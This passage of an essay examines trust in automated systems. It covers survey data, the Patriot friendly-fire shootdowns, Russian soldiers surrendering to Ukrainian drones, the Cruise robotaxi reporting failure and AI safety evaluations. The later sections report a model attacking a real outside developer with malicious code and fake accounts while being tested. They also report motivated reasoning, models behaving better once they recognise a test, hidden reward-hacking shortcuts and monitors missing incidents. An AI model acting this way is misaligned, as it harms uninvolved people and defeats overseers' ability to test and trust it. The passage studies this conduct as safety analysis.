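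Both samples consist of Americans who volunteered an opinion about hypothetical machines. Lushenko gives the direction of the effects but not their size, so readers cannot tell how many extra civilian deaths would cancel out the appeal of a successful mission.

### What the public says in different countries

In a 2025 survey of 48,340 people worldwide by Gillespie and colleagues, nearly half said they were willing to trust AI. They trusted AI in healthcare more than generative AI or AI for human resources. The overall figure doesn't show whether the rest doubted the machines or the companies and governments that run them. Surveys have found higher trust in AI in countries with emerging economies, and Everett and colleagues suggest that this might reflect people's trust in their governments to regulate it. A survey could test this by asking the same people about AI and the institutions behind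 it, then checking whether those who distrust the company or the government still trust the machine.

Some researchers ask people about their trust and also test it with real money. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) asked people in several countries how much they trusted an AI system and then had them play a game with it. Each player started with 100 points, worth real money, and could send any number of them to the AI. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the AI decided how many to return. If a player sent 40 points, the AI received 120. The player finished with 120 points if the AI returned half, but only 60 if it kept everything. Players gained by sending points only if the AI returned more than a third of what it received.

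The researchers also told players that the AI was trying to maximise its own points. In a single round, such a trustee has no reason to return anything, so anyone who sent points was either gambling or expecting something better than self-interest. Most experiments on trust in machines lack this conflict of interest. Making the AI more humanlike led people to see it as more human, but the effects on trust differed between countries, so an army that had tested a gentle voice on its own citizens couldn't assume that it would reassure anyone in the town.

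A country's average trust in AI is no better a guide to how its people would regard a particular robot. Dang and Li reviewed more than 500 studies from 62 countries and converted people's trust in AI to a scale from 0 to 100. Spain averaged about 47 and Malaysia about 80, and Iraq was among the countries with relatively high trust. Some of the Iraqi respondents may well remember foreign soldiers at checkpoints, and a person can think well of AI in general, or of a translation app, and still be terrified of a foreign army's armed robot.

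None of these experiments or surveys set out to study civilians under occupation. Their participants were mostly laboratory visitors, online volunteers or members of the armed forces, who could withdraw at any time. Surveys of people queuing at a real checkpoint might be unreliable, because residents who suspected that the army would read their answers would have a strong reason to say they trusted the robot completely, even if they did not.

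## What happened when people depended on machines in war and on city streets

An officer risks nothing by saying in a survey that he would trust an armed machine. On the night of 22 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, an American crew in Kuwait had about a minute to decide whether to trust such a machine.

### The Patriot crews

The crew was operating a battery of Patriots, missiles that shoot down aircraft and other missiles. A battery's radar and software track and classify objects in the air. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

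The crew shot down a British Tornado on its way back to base, killing both men on board instantly. A symbol on the crew's screen had indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. Their equipment had sent a coded query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no answer. Their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence.

According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew knew little about what else was flying because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They also lacked one of the sets of identification codes that coalition aircraft used. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and the descending Tornado met them. If the crew had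 waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had taught them little about spotting false alarms.

The Tornado's crew also depended on the Patriot, though they had no say in how it worked. They flew at the published speed and height, and the navigator checked the switches on the device that should have answered the query. The device had probably lost power without triggering a warning in the cockpit. The crew could have followed a procedure for returning without it, but only if they had known it had failed.

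After this, commanders left the Patriots in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that somebody would check before anything fired. The army psychologist John Hawley describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how that precaution failed. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. He either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and a missile launched. It homed in on a nearby US Navy F-18, and the pilot died.

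These crews trusted the Patriot because the army told them to, and the army trusted it largely because of its record in the Gulf War of 1991. Near misses had been reported in that war, and in 1992 John Hawley wrote a paper warning against relying on the automatic mode. The engineers had adapted that mode from Safeguard, a system for defending against the first salvo of a nuclear war, when a mistaken shot would have been a minor concern. The army later cut its crews' training and experience anyway.

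The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 9 Patriot engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles in 2003, at least 8 of them successful, amid about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Patriots shot down 2 of those aircraft, or one in about 20,500 flights. That rate was low, but the crew needed to know how often the system was right when it reported a missile, and 2 of the 11 targets it fired on were friendly aircraft. The table, whose last two rows are invented, shows how that share depends on the war.

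| | Enemy missiles engaged | Friendly aircraft shot down | Share of engagements that were mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The war of 2003 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| The same war with a tenth of the false alarms | 9 | 0.2 on average | 2% |
| A war with a hundred times as many missiles | 900 | 2 | 0.2% |

Two incidents are too few to establish a precise rate, but the comparison explains how the army could go so wrong. The Board thought the largely automatic design would suit heavy missile attacks. In the war the army actually fought, the same dispositions made deferring to the machine much more dangerous. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, wondered why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all. "We ruled the skies in Iraq," he said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*.

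The developer, the army and the crews all wanted the Tornado to get home. None of them had bad values, and no enemy had tricked the software, but the missile criteria were still wrong. An army board recommended reprimanding the officer who gave the order about the launchers. John Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the army had trained them to do.

The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles usually arrive too soon for anyone to ask permission, so this more or less took the Patriots out of the war. The army now teaches crews to question the system, though similar mistakes still happened in later tests when events didn't follow the script. John Hawley thinks crews should build trust through experience and that it should always be specific to a situation. Such trust is grounded in the user's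 reasons, provided the user has had enough time to acquire them.

People know about these incidents because three men died and two governments investigated. The near misses of 1991 survive only as anecdotes. Famous failures of automated weapons can show how such weapons fail, but working out how often they fail also requires a count of the uneventful days, which the Board happened to have.

### Surrendering to a drone

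In November 2022 the Ukrainian military released film of a Russian soldier who threw down his weapon, raised his hands and followed a drone to Ukrainian lines. A Ukrainian spokesman said in the Deccan Herald that nobody had planned the surrender, but the army decided to try the method again. By the middle of December its General Staff had published a video in Russian explaining how to surrender to a drone. Meduza's *Ukraine General Staff posts Russian how-to video for guided surrender* (2022) describes the procedure. The soldier contacts a project called "I Want to Live" and gets a time and a place. When the drone appears, he raises his hands and follows it at walking pace. If its battery runs out, he has to wait in the open for another drone.

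The promise comes from the Ukrainian state. On I Want to Live's *About the project* page, the state guarantees prisoners treatment under the Geneva Conventions, Red Cross supervision, three meals a day, medical care and contact with their families. They can also choose whether to return to Russia in an exchange. The drone's manufacturer promises nothing, and the soldier probably doesn't know who made it.

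A Russian soldier deciding whether to surrender to a drone knows that drones usually attack men like him. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 occupiers surrendered this winter thanks to UAV-operating units* reports that Ukrainian drones "eliminated" 88,898 Russian troops in the winter of 2025–26, nearly 900 for each man who surrendered to a drone unit. But this ratio doesn't measure the risk of surrendering, which depends on how many men tried. Following the drone was a good bet if 110 men tried and 100 survived, but not if 1,000 tried. The ministry gives no figure for attempts, and men who died trying to surrender can't report what happened.

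Outside evidence about whether Ukraine keeps its promise is mixed. According to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine* (2025), the commission had earlier reported cases from 2022 in which Ukrainian troops shot Russians who were surrendering or already captured, but it knew of no later allegations of that kind. It did find that both sides had used drones to kill wounded soldiers, which is a war crime. In one Ukrainian video from December 2024, drone operators let a badly wounded Russian smoke a cigarette before dropping explosives on him.

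Ukraine has kept its promise of decent treatment only in part. Lederer (2026) reports in *Over 16,000 civilians detained by Russia during the war in Ukraine* that about half of the 816 Russian prisoners of war interviewed by UN staff described torture or ill-treatment, mainly in the early stages of captivity. Conditions generally complied with the law once prisoners reached Ukraine's permanent detention facilities. The figures cover prisoners in general, not just those who followed a drone, and any who were still in Ukrainian custody when interviewed might have been guarded in what they said.

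Ukraine also can't promise to stop the Russians from shooting. In February 2026 two soldiers were walking behind a Ukrainian drone when a Russian drone attacked them. One died and the other reached the Ukrainian positions. UNITED24 Media published an account from "I Want to Live" in which both men clearly had their hands up.

These soldiers could rely on Ukraine's interest in taking prisoners, even though they had little reason to expect its goodwill. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, called each prisoner "another opportunity to bring our defenders home", since Ukraine can exchange him for one of its own. This is Hardin's kind of trust, and it lasts only as long as the interest behind it, so it would be a poor reason to surrender if the exchanges stopped.

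A Ukrainian soldier should be wary of following a Russian drone, even if it is the same model as a Ukrainian one. UN investigators concluded that Russian forces had a policy of killing Ukrainians who surrendered, partly because deserters from different units described almost identical orders. A person steers the drone, so the soldier needs to know about that person and the army giving the orders. Knowing the developer's values or the drone's own dispositions would hardly help him decide whether to follow it.

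Lord expected that robots could show more restraint than frightened soldiers, for example when an enemy surrenders. An infantryman who accepts a surrender may be walking up to a man with a grenade, while a drone operator risks only the drone. Being safe makes it easier to show mercy but doesn't guarantee it, since the operators with the cigarette video were just as safe.

The law is also somewhat unclear about when the soldier becomes entitled to protection. In Iraq, an American helicopter crew killed two insurgents who were trying to surrender, after receiving legal advice that nobody can surrender to an aircraft. Two officers who teach law at American military colleges reject that view in Articles of War's *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (2023). They argue that a Russian who turns up, raises his hands and follows the drone has surrendered, because its operator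 controls him much as a lone infantryman would. On the stricter view, he isn't entitled to protection during the walk, when he needs it most, because he has surrendered only when he reaches Ukrainian troops.

In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade attacked a Russian position near Kharkiv with flying drones and explosive ground robots. When another robot approached the ruined dugout, the men inside surrendered to avoid being blown up, according to the brigade's account in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender* (2025). Gwara Media adds that they wrote "We want to surrender" on a piece of paper. A columnist in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) wrote that there were seventeen of them and that the robot had broadcast a message telling them to surrender or die.

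These men were mainly complying, since staying put meant almost certain death. They must have thought the robot might hold fire, or writing the note would have been pointless. But their surrender is very weak evidence that they trusted the robot, and no evidence that such trust would have been justified.

The numbers have grown since, although they come mostly from one side. In October 2026 Ukraine announced that it had captured more than 250 Russians in an operation that included dropping robots behind their lines (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026, *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*). In April, President Zelensky described an attack in which drones and ground robots alone took a Russian position, but he did not say where or when it happened. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that nobody could therefore verify the attack, and that Ukraine hopes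 to trade its drone technology for military support. Ukraine has a strong incentive to make surrendering to its machines sound common and safe, and Russia to make it sound fatal.

Most of the machines in these stories weren't making the decisions. Operators controlled the robots in the October operation remotely, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *„Trojanische“ Panzer und Kampfroboter zwingen russische Soldaten zur Kapitulation* (2026). Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* attributed the capture to an "AI-robot", but the manufacturer told UNITED24 Media, apparently about the same capture, that the robot had guided the soldiers under remote control.

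Real autonomy has been rare, but *Line Crossed?* (2026), in Small Wars Journal, reports that a Ukrainian manufacturer has confirmed a test near Bakhmut in which ten drones flew toward the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. They killed two Russian soldiers without any human involvement. Under those instructions, the drones would presumably have killed the men even if they had tried to surrender.

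### What civilians think of the drones overhead

Short-range drones killed at least 307 civilians and injured 1,677 in government-controlled parts of Ukraine from June to November 2025, according to the UN human rights office's (OHCHR) *Situation of human rights in Ukraine* (2026). They killed another 25 in occupied territory. The office attributes such deaths to operators who are either unwilling or unable to tell civilians from soldiers. Civilians can't know which kind of operator is watching them. Better cameras would help protect them from operators who are unable to tell the difference, but would make unwilling operators more dangerous.

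Casualty figures don't measure what people think of the army that sends the drones. Asking them directly is risky in wartime, for the same reason that a survey at the resident's checkpoint would be. For *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime* (2013), Jason Lyall, Graeme Blair and Kosuke Imai used an indirect method in Afghanistan. They asked men in 204 villages, in mostly Pashtun provinces, what they thought of various reforms. Some men heard only about the reform, while others heard that the foreign forces or the Taliban supported it. If a reform was less popular among men who heard that the foreign forces supported it, the difference measured how people felt about those forces without anyone having to speak against them.

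Villagers harmed by the foreign forces supported them less and the Taliban more. Harm from the Taliban reduced support for the Taliban much less. If the same were true in the resident's town, one wrongful shooting by the army's robot would reduce support for the army more than a similar killing by the insurgents would reduce support for the insurgents. These findings fit Egnell's doubts that foreign troops could earn legitimacy by supplying aid and security.

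The best-known evidence on drones seems to conflict. It comes from north-west Pakistan, where American drones attacked militants for over a decade. Law clinics at Stanford and New York University reported in *Living Under Drones* (2012) that people were afraid to attend funerals or gather in groups. In *Do U.S. Drone Strikes Cause Blowback?* (2018), Aqil Shah found little evidence that the strikes drove people to join the militants. A large majority of his interviewees from North Waziristan supported the strikes, and many preferred them to the Pakistani army's offensives.

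The choice of interviewees may explain some of the difference. The law clinics found many of theirs through an organisation that represented victims, and Shah looked for well-informed people, so neither group was a random sample. Both findings could also be true of the same person. Someone might be glad that drones are killing the militants who run his village, and still keep his children indoors when he hears one. He could prefer drones to the army's artillery without trusting either. None of this tests Simpson's idea that civilians would take robots as a sign of weak commitment, and people flew all of these drones remotely.

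### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025. The two then fell out over how the department could use Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted access for all lawful purposes, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains.

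In February 2026, after talks failed, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government designated the company a supply chain risk. The designation restricted the armed forces' use of Claude and defence contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. The Defense Department relied on two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

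Two courts reached opposite conclusions about the US government's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August, a federal judge in California found one designation illegal, calling it "unlawful retaliation", and did not think that Anthropic's products posed a meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, which allowed the Pentagon to go on removing Claude from its systems (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic disagreed with the decision and said it was considering further review.

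The department has a serious argument. A commander has to know that a system will work when he needs it, and an elected government can claim that it, rather than a supplier, should decide which lawful operations to carry out. The majority in Washington thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from performing national security tasks. The majority didn't have to find that Anthropic had done so or ever would.

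Anthropic argued in court that the designation was arbitrary, exceeded the department's powers and violated the constitution. Its concern about the uses themselves is also serious. Limiting use to "all lawful purposes" is only as good a safeguard as the law, which can lag behind what machines make possible. A company that knows its model's weaknesses may also be better able than its customer to judge when the model should not be left in control of a weapon.

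This quarrel is about the fourth and fifth links in the chain of five. Anthropic kept to its stated limits under heavy pressure from a government, which is better evidence of its values than a published code, because a code is easy to write. The evidence is imperfect, since a company may also gain customers and staff by standing up to the Pentagon. But the same firmness made the department trust the company less. If the soldier at the checkpoint had a robot that ran on Claude, he might worry that its maker would one day make it refuse an order, while the resident might hope it would.

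Anthropic's limits would protect her less than she might expect. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would rule out a robot that decides by itself whom to shoot, but perhaps not one that fires only when a soldier presses a button. The ban on mass surveillance covers only domestic surveillance, and she lives in a foreign country, so on its face it wouldn't stop the army from recording her every morning. A developer also can't protect her if the army removes its product and buys a robot from a company with fewer restrictions.

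### The Cruise robotaxi

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by the company Cruise. The taxi braked hard but hit her too. It stopped, then started moving again with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

The taxi moved because its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side collision, after which it was supposed to pull over out of traffic. Pulling over is usually right, but it was dreadful here because the software had lost track of the woman, an example of the trouble with recognising context that Danks described. No enemy had staged the accident, and the other driver fled.

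The woman hadn't booked the taxi and knew nothing about its software. Other people were supposed to have checked it for her, above all the regulators who had given Cruise its permits. The regulators relied on what Cruise told them, so her safety depended partly on the company's honesty.

The next day, Cruise's staff met officials and meant to show them the video of the whole accident, but a poor internet connection seems to have kept some officials from seeing it properly. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, although more than a hundred employees knew about it by then. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It didn't find that the staff had set out to deceive anyone. The firm was judging its own client, but even if it was right, regulators couldn't rely on Cruise to tell them what they most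 needed to know.

Counting miles wouldn't have revealed the fault either. Cruise's cars had driven about five million miles without a driver. By the rule of three, even no accidents over that distance would rule out only rates above one in about 1.7 million miles. Cruise later estimated that, without a software change, a similar accident would happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. The case is too dramatic to show how dangerous robotaxis are on average, but it is good evidence of what one company did when it had bad news to report.

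San Francisco had some protections that the resident's town lacks. California's Department of Motor Vehicles could get the full video, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, three weeks after the accident. Cruise then recalled its cars to change how they behaved after a collision. Officials could act without knowing whether the company's managers were good people, because Cruise needed their permission to operate, whereas an occupying army doesn't need permission from the resident.

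In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the accident that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. A month later its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxis.

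## What tests of AI models reveal about their dispositions

Cruise's taxis drove five million miles without a driver, and throughout that time their software was disposed to pull over after certain crashes, even with a person trapped underneath. Nobody noticed until such a crash happened. If trustworthiness is a disposition to meet one's obligations, as Simion and Kelp hold, then calling the checkpoint robot trustworthy is partly a claim about what it would do in situations that haven't occurred yet, such as a wall falling or the army's orders changing. People can't observe what it would do there, so they have to infer it from what the robot has done, what it says about itself or how it works inside.

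Dispositions are easier to study in large language models, the systems behind Claude and ChatGPT, than in people. Researchers can start the same model hundreds of times from the same point, question one copy while another continues the task, and read the reasoning that many models write out before they act.

Behaviour is the most direct evidence, but it covers only the conditions that somebody has tried. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, considers it much harder to find out whether a model will misbehave given the chance than to find out what it can do. Asking a model questions is easier than staging tests, and can cover situations that would be too dangerous to stage. But an answer is also a piece of behaviour, and a model may act differently on the job than it does in an interview. It is also unclear whether models can observe their own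 workings. Researchers have repeatedly tested this by inserting a concept into a model's internal activity and asking whether it notices anything. Shiller (2026) reviews a year of such results in *LLM Introspection*, calls them "fairly messy" and thinks that other factors explain much of what looks like introspection. The robot's explanation of why it turned the resident back might therefore be no better informed than a bystander's guess.

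Evidence from inside a model could in principle reveal a tendency before it shows in behaviour. But researchers often don't know which internal features cause a model's behaviour, so they may find a feature without being able to tell whether it will affect what the model does.

### An attack during a test

In July 2026 UK AISI was running cybersecurity challenges in which a model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tests models with internet access and some safety filters turned off to see what they can do. When permitted methods failed in one run, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 targeted a software project on the real internet, run by a developer who had nothing to do with the test. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to press the developer to accept it. When another programmer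 warned that the code was malicious, the model called this an honest mistake and tried again. The developer never accepted the code, and the institute found no real harm.

This was the worst of several cases. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute tested seven models in 122 runs and found 19 actions outside the permitted limits, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 exceeded the limits in 9 of its 43 runs, about one in five, and calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

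The testers had also made mistakes. XenoSpectrum reports that in some challenges, their instructions prohibited using the network that a model needed for the intended solution. Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs where it had such instructions. A person in that position could have reported that the task was impossible. The checkpoint robot would be in a similar position if it were ordered to clear the queue by noon and search every van thoroughly, but there were too many vans to do both.

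### Replaying the attack

When a model works on a long task, software periodically summarises its earlier work, and the model continues from the summary. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, used this to replay the incident for UK AISI. They made a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code and replaced misleading words in it, such as "persona" for a real person, with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, which stated or suggested that the developer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. They let the model continue from each version for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet access faked the replies to its actions. Separately, they asked it questions about the same situation.

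After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but its behaviour didn't change. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. If its true rate of attack in that situation were below about 89%, this result would have had a less than 5% chance of occurring (0.887²⁵ ≈ 0.05).

The researchers then added a section to the summary that told the model not to attack, and it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. An explicit prohibition therefore changed the model's behavior in most runs, whereas information about who would get hurt had changed only what it said. The prohibition was added on top of the 16 clarifications, so its effect alone is unknown. It also appeared in the model's notes, and a model might more reliably obey orders from the developer or the user, who usually give them. With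 so few runs, the true rate of continuing could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

A guard like this would be dangerous to the resident because being a real baker on her way to work would not be enough to make it spare her, though it might do so if the army had told it to.

Mythos 5 may have recognized that the attack was wrong only when asked about harm, because the task itself did not draw its attention to harm. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models explicitly reasoned in writing about harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model. A soldier can likewise give the right answers in a class on the laws of war and not think of them on patrol. The models' answers were a poor guide to their conduct, whether the cause was indifference or inattention.

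Mythos 5 was the worst of the seven models that the researchers compared, but six of them often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said that an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Anthropic's later Opus 5.5, never attacked. The gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked simply whether the developer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Models that stopped attacking usually did not undo what they had already done to the developer. If a robot knocked the resident down by mistake, she would want it to help her as well as stop.

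### Reasons that all pointed the same way

When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the developer was real, it often said no and gave bad reasons. It took a file that programmers write for their AI coding assistants as a sign that the project was bait, though many real projects have one. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as proof that the surroundings were artificial, though the date was correct. It also argued circularly that the exercise had to be solvable and attacking the developer was the only way left to solve it, so the developer had to be part of the exercise.

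Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated, which let the model carry on. Ordinary errors should sometimes support the opposite conclusion. Less capable Anthropic models also made these errors less often, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks, whether or not the beliefs that let them finish were true. This explanation is a hypothesis, since they had no access to the training.

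If it is right, it poses a problem for Roff and Danks's proposal that soldiers should learn why a machine acts as it does. A handler who read the checkpoint robot's log might find a reason for every shot (the woman was running, her bag was heavy, her scarf hid her face) and be reassured. But those reasons would be evidence of the robot's priorities only if they had led to the shots. The handler might do better to count how often the robot's doubtful judgements favoured finishing its task.

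### A hundred other scenarios

The result of a single replay could depend entirely on the details of one incident, so the researchers also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. In each scenario, they gave the model a cybersecurity challenge and told it what it was allowed to attack. The table shows the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason models gave when they did not.

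| Model | Runs | Tried to attack an outsider | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Forbidden or harmful |
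| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have spotless records, but their dispositions may differ. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that attacking an outsider was wrong or out of bounds, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack would be too difficult. These two kinds of reasoning may lead to the same behaviour until an attack becomes easy. The researchers warn that models often gave a mixture of reasons and that some were hard to classify, so the last column is only a rough guide.

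Even taken at face value, 300 clean runs rule out only rates above 1%, by the rule of three. The runs covered 100 scenarios three times each, so they are less informative than runs of 300 different scenarios would have been. Opus 4.8's figure is probably too low because most of its runs ended early when it ran out of space for text.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5 often continued the attack in the replay, which began with it already under way. In the 100 scenarios, which began after failed attempts at the challenge but with no attack on an outsider under way, they hardly ever went on to attack one. A model's behavior may therefore depend on how far a course of action has already gone. UK AISI now has a test for this, in which a model takes over after its earlier reasoning and actions have begun an attempt to sabotage safety research. If an army started all its trials before the robot had done anything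 wrong, it would learn little about whether the robot stops once it has.

A model's behaviour can depend heavily on the test setting. Anthropic used to test whether two copies of a model would drift into spiritual talk when left to converse. *Did Claude Lose Religion, or Did Anthropic's Tests Miss It?* (Korpman, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 5% of such conversations but in 98% of monologues. The behaviour is harmless, but the conversations alone would have suggested that the model had almost no tendency towards it.

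### Evidence of restraint

Some results favour the models. The attack rate fell steeply in the Anthropic models released after Mythos 5. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google's model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

The largest search also found few serious incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other people's systems during tests. People had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake made this false. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access, and found the same four incidents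 and nothing else as serious.

This is good evidence that such incidents are rare across everything Anthropic's models did in that collection. It is much weaker evidence about what they do when they have both a reason and an opportunity to attack, since they probably had neither in most of the transcripts. The search also relied on a model to read the transcripts. Anthropic had found that its usual monitor would probably have missed one of the incidents, because the faulty reasoning of the model being monitored made its actions look legitimate, and a similar reviewer could make similar mistakes.

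Anthropic (2026) has also run simulations to provoke serious misconduct in models from six developers. Tests designed to find failures overstate how often models fail in ordinary use. But insurgents will also look for failures, so for a robot in a hostile setting, these tests are closer to the real conditions than a survey of ordinary use.

### Models that recognise a test

The newer models may also have shown restraint because they recognised what the researchers were testing. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, a check on whether it would act as intended and respect its limits, in only 2% of the 100-scenario runs. Later Anthropic models raised it far more often. Anthropic has suggested that better training may have improved their conduct, while UK AISI says it can't rule out that they were careful because they knew someone was checking.

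A small calculation shows why this matters. Let *a* be the rate at which a model misbehaves when it is tempted and thinks nobody is testing its conduct, and let *t* be the share of tests it recognises. Suppose it behaves perfectly in those. The rate that testers see is then

*a* × (1 − *t*).

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested, and never when it does. If it recognises half the tests, testers see misconduct in 5% of runs. If a newer model with the same disposition recognises 90% of the tests, they see it in 1%. The model appears to have improved fivefold, but it behaves just as badly outside tests. Clean records also become less informative. If a model had no failures in 300 runs but recognised 90% of them as tests, only about 30 runs are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested, and 30 clean runs rule out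 only failure rates above 10%.

Real models are more complicated, and nobody knows how much recognising a test changes what they do. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, looks at the figures Anthropic published for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits, the model's internal activity suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. But Anthropic offered little or no estimate of whether the effect made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If Claude did, recognising a test would not spoil the evidence, because *t* does so only when combined with a change in behaviour.

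Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that recognised an emissions test. A model may learn to recognise a test and behave differently during it without anyone intending this, so a developer could publish impressive test results in good faith and still mislead the resident.

A model can also suspect that its surroundings are fake without suspecting that anyone is judging its conduct. This may make it behave worse, because it has less reason to hold back if the people it would attack aren't real. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of the 100-scenario runs that the replies to its actions were fabricated. Its 32% rate of attack may therefore overstate how often it would attack real people, although the attacks broke its instructions in any case. However, models sometimes suspect this wrongly. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI report in which a model showed signs of believing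 it was in a simulation in 0.76% of traffic from real work inside the company. They recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that nothing around it is real, since Mythos 5 said the same about a real developer.

### When training changes what a model writes

Nearly all of this depends on the reasoning that models write before they act. Training can make that reasoning less informative, as Google discovered by accident. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of getting credit for a task without properly doing it, such as changing tests so that a faulty program passes. Dragan and Popa report that shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

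Part of the apparent improvement came from the model no longer mentioning the behaviour in its reasoning while still engaging in it, so someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the training had succeeded. Penalising a model for admitting to a behaviour discourages the admission, but it discourages the behaviour only if the model can't do it without admitting it. Google cites this episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. It happened in one training run, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

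An army could easily repeat the mistake. Suppose officers dislike reading in the checkpoint robot's log that it considered firing on a child, and the developer trains the robot until such entries disappear. The robot might now consider firing on children less often, or it might only have stopped recording when it does. The soldier beside it would no longer have those entries, which were his only warning.

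### Reading the inside

If a model's words don't reveal its dispositions, its internal activity might. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a tool that translates this activity, which consists of long lists of numbers, into plain sentences. One module describes the numbers in words, and another tries to rebuild them from the description alone. A closer match indicates that the description carried more information. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Counting the times a model mentions a test will therefore underestimate how often it recognises one.

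The training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the numbers, even if the descriptions are false, so a convincing one could still be wrong. The researchers therefore checked their main findings by other methods.

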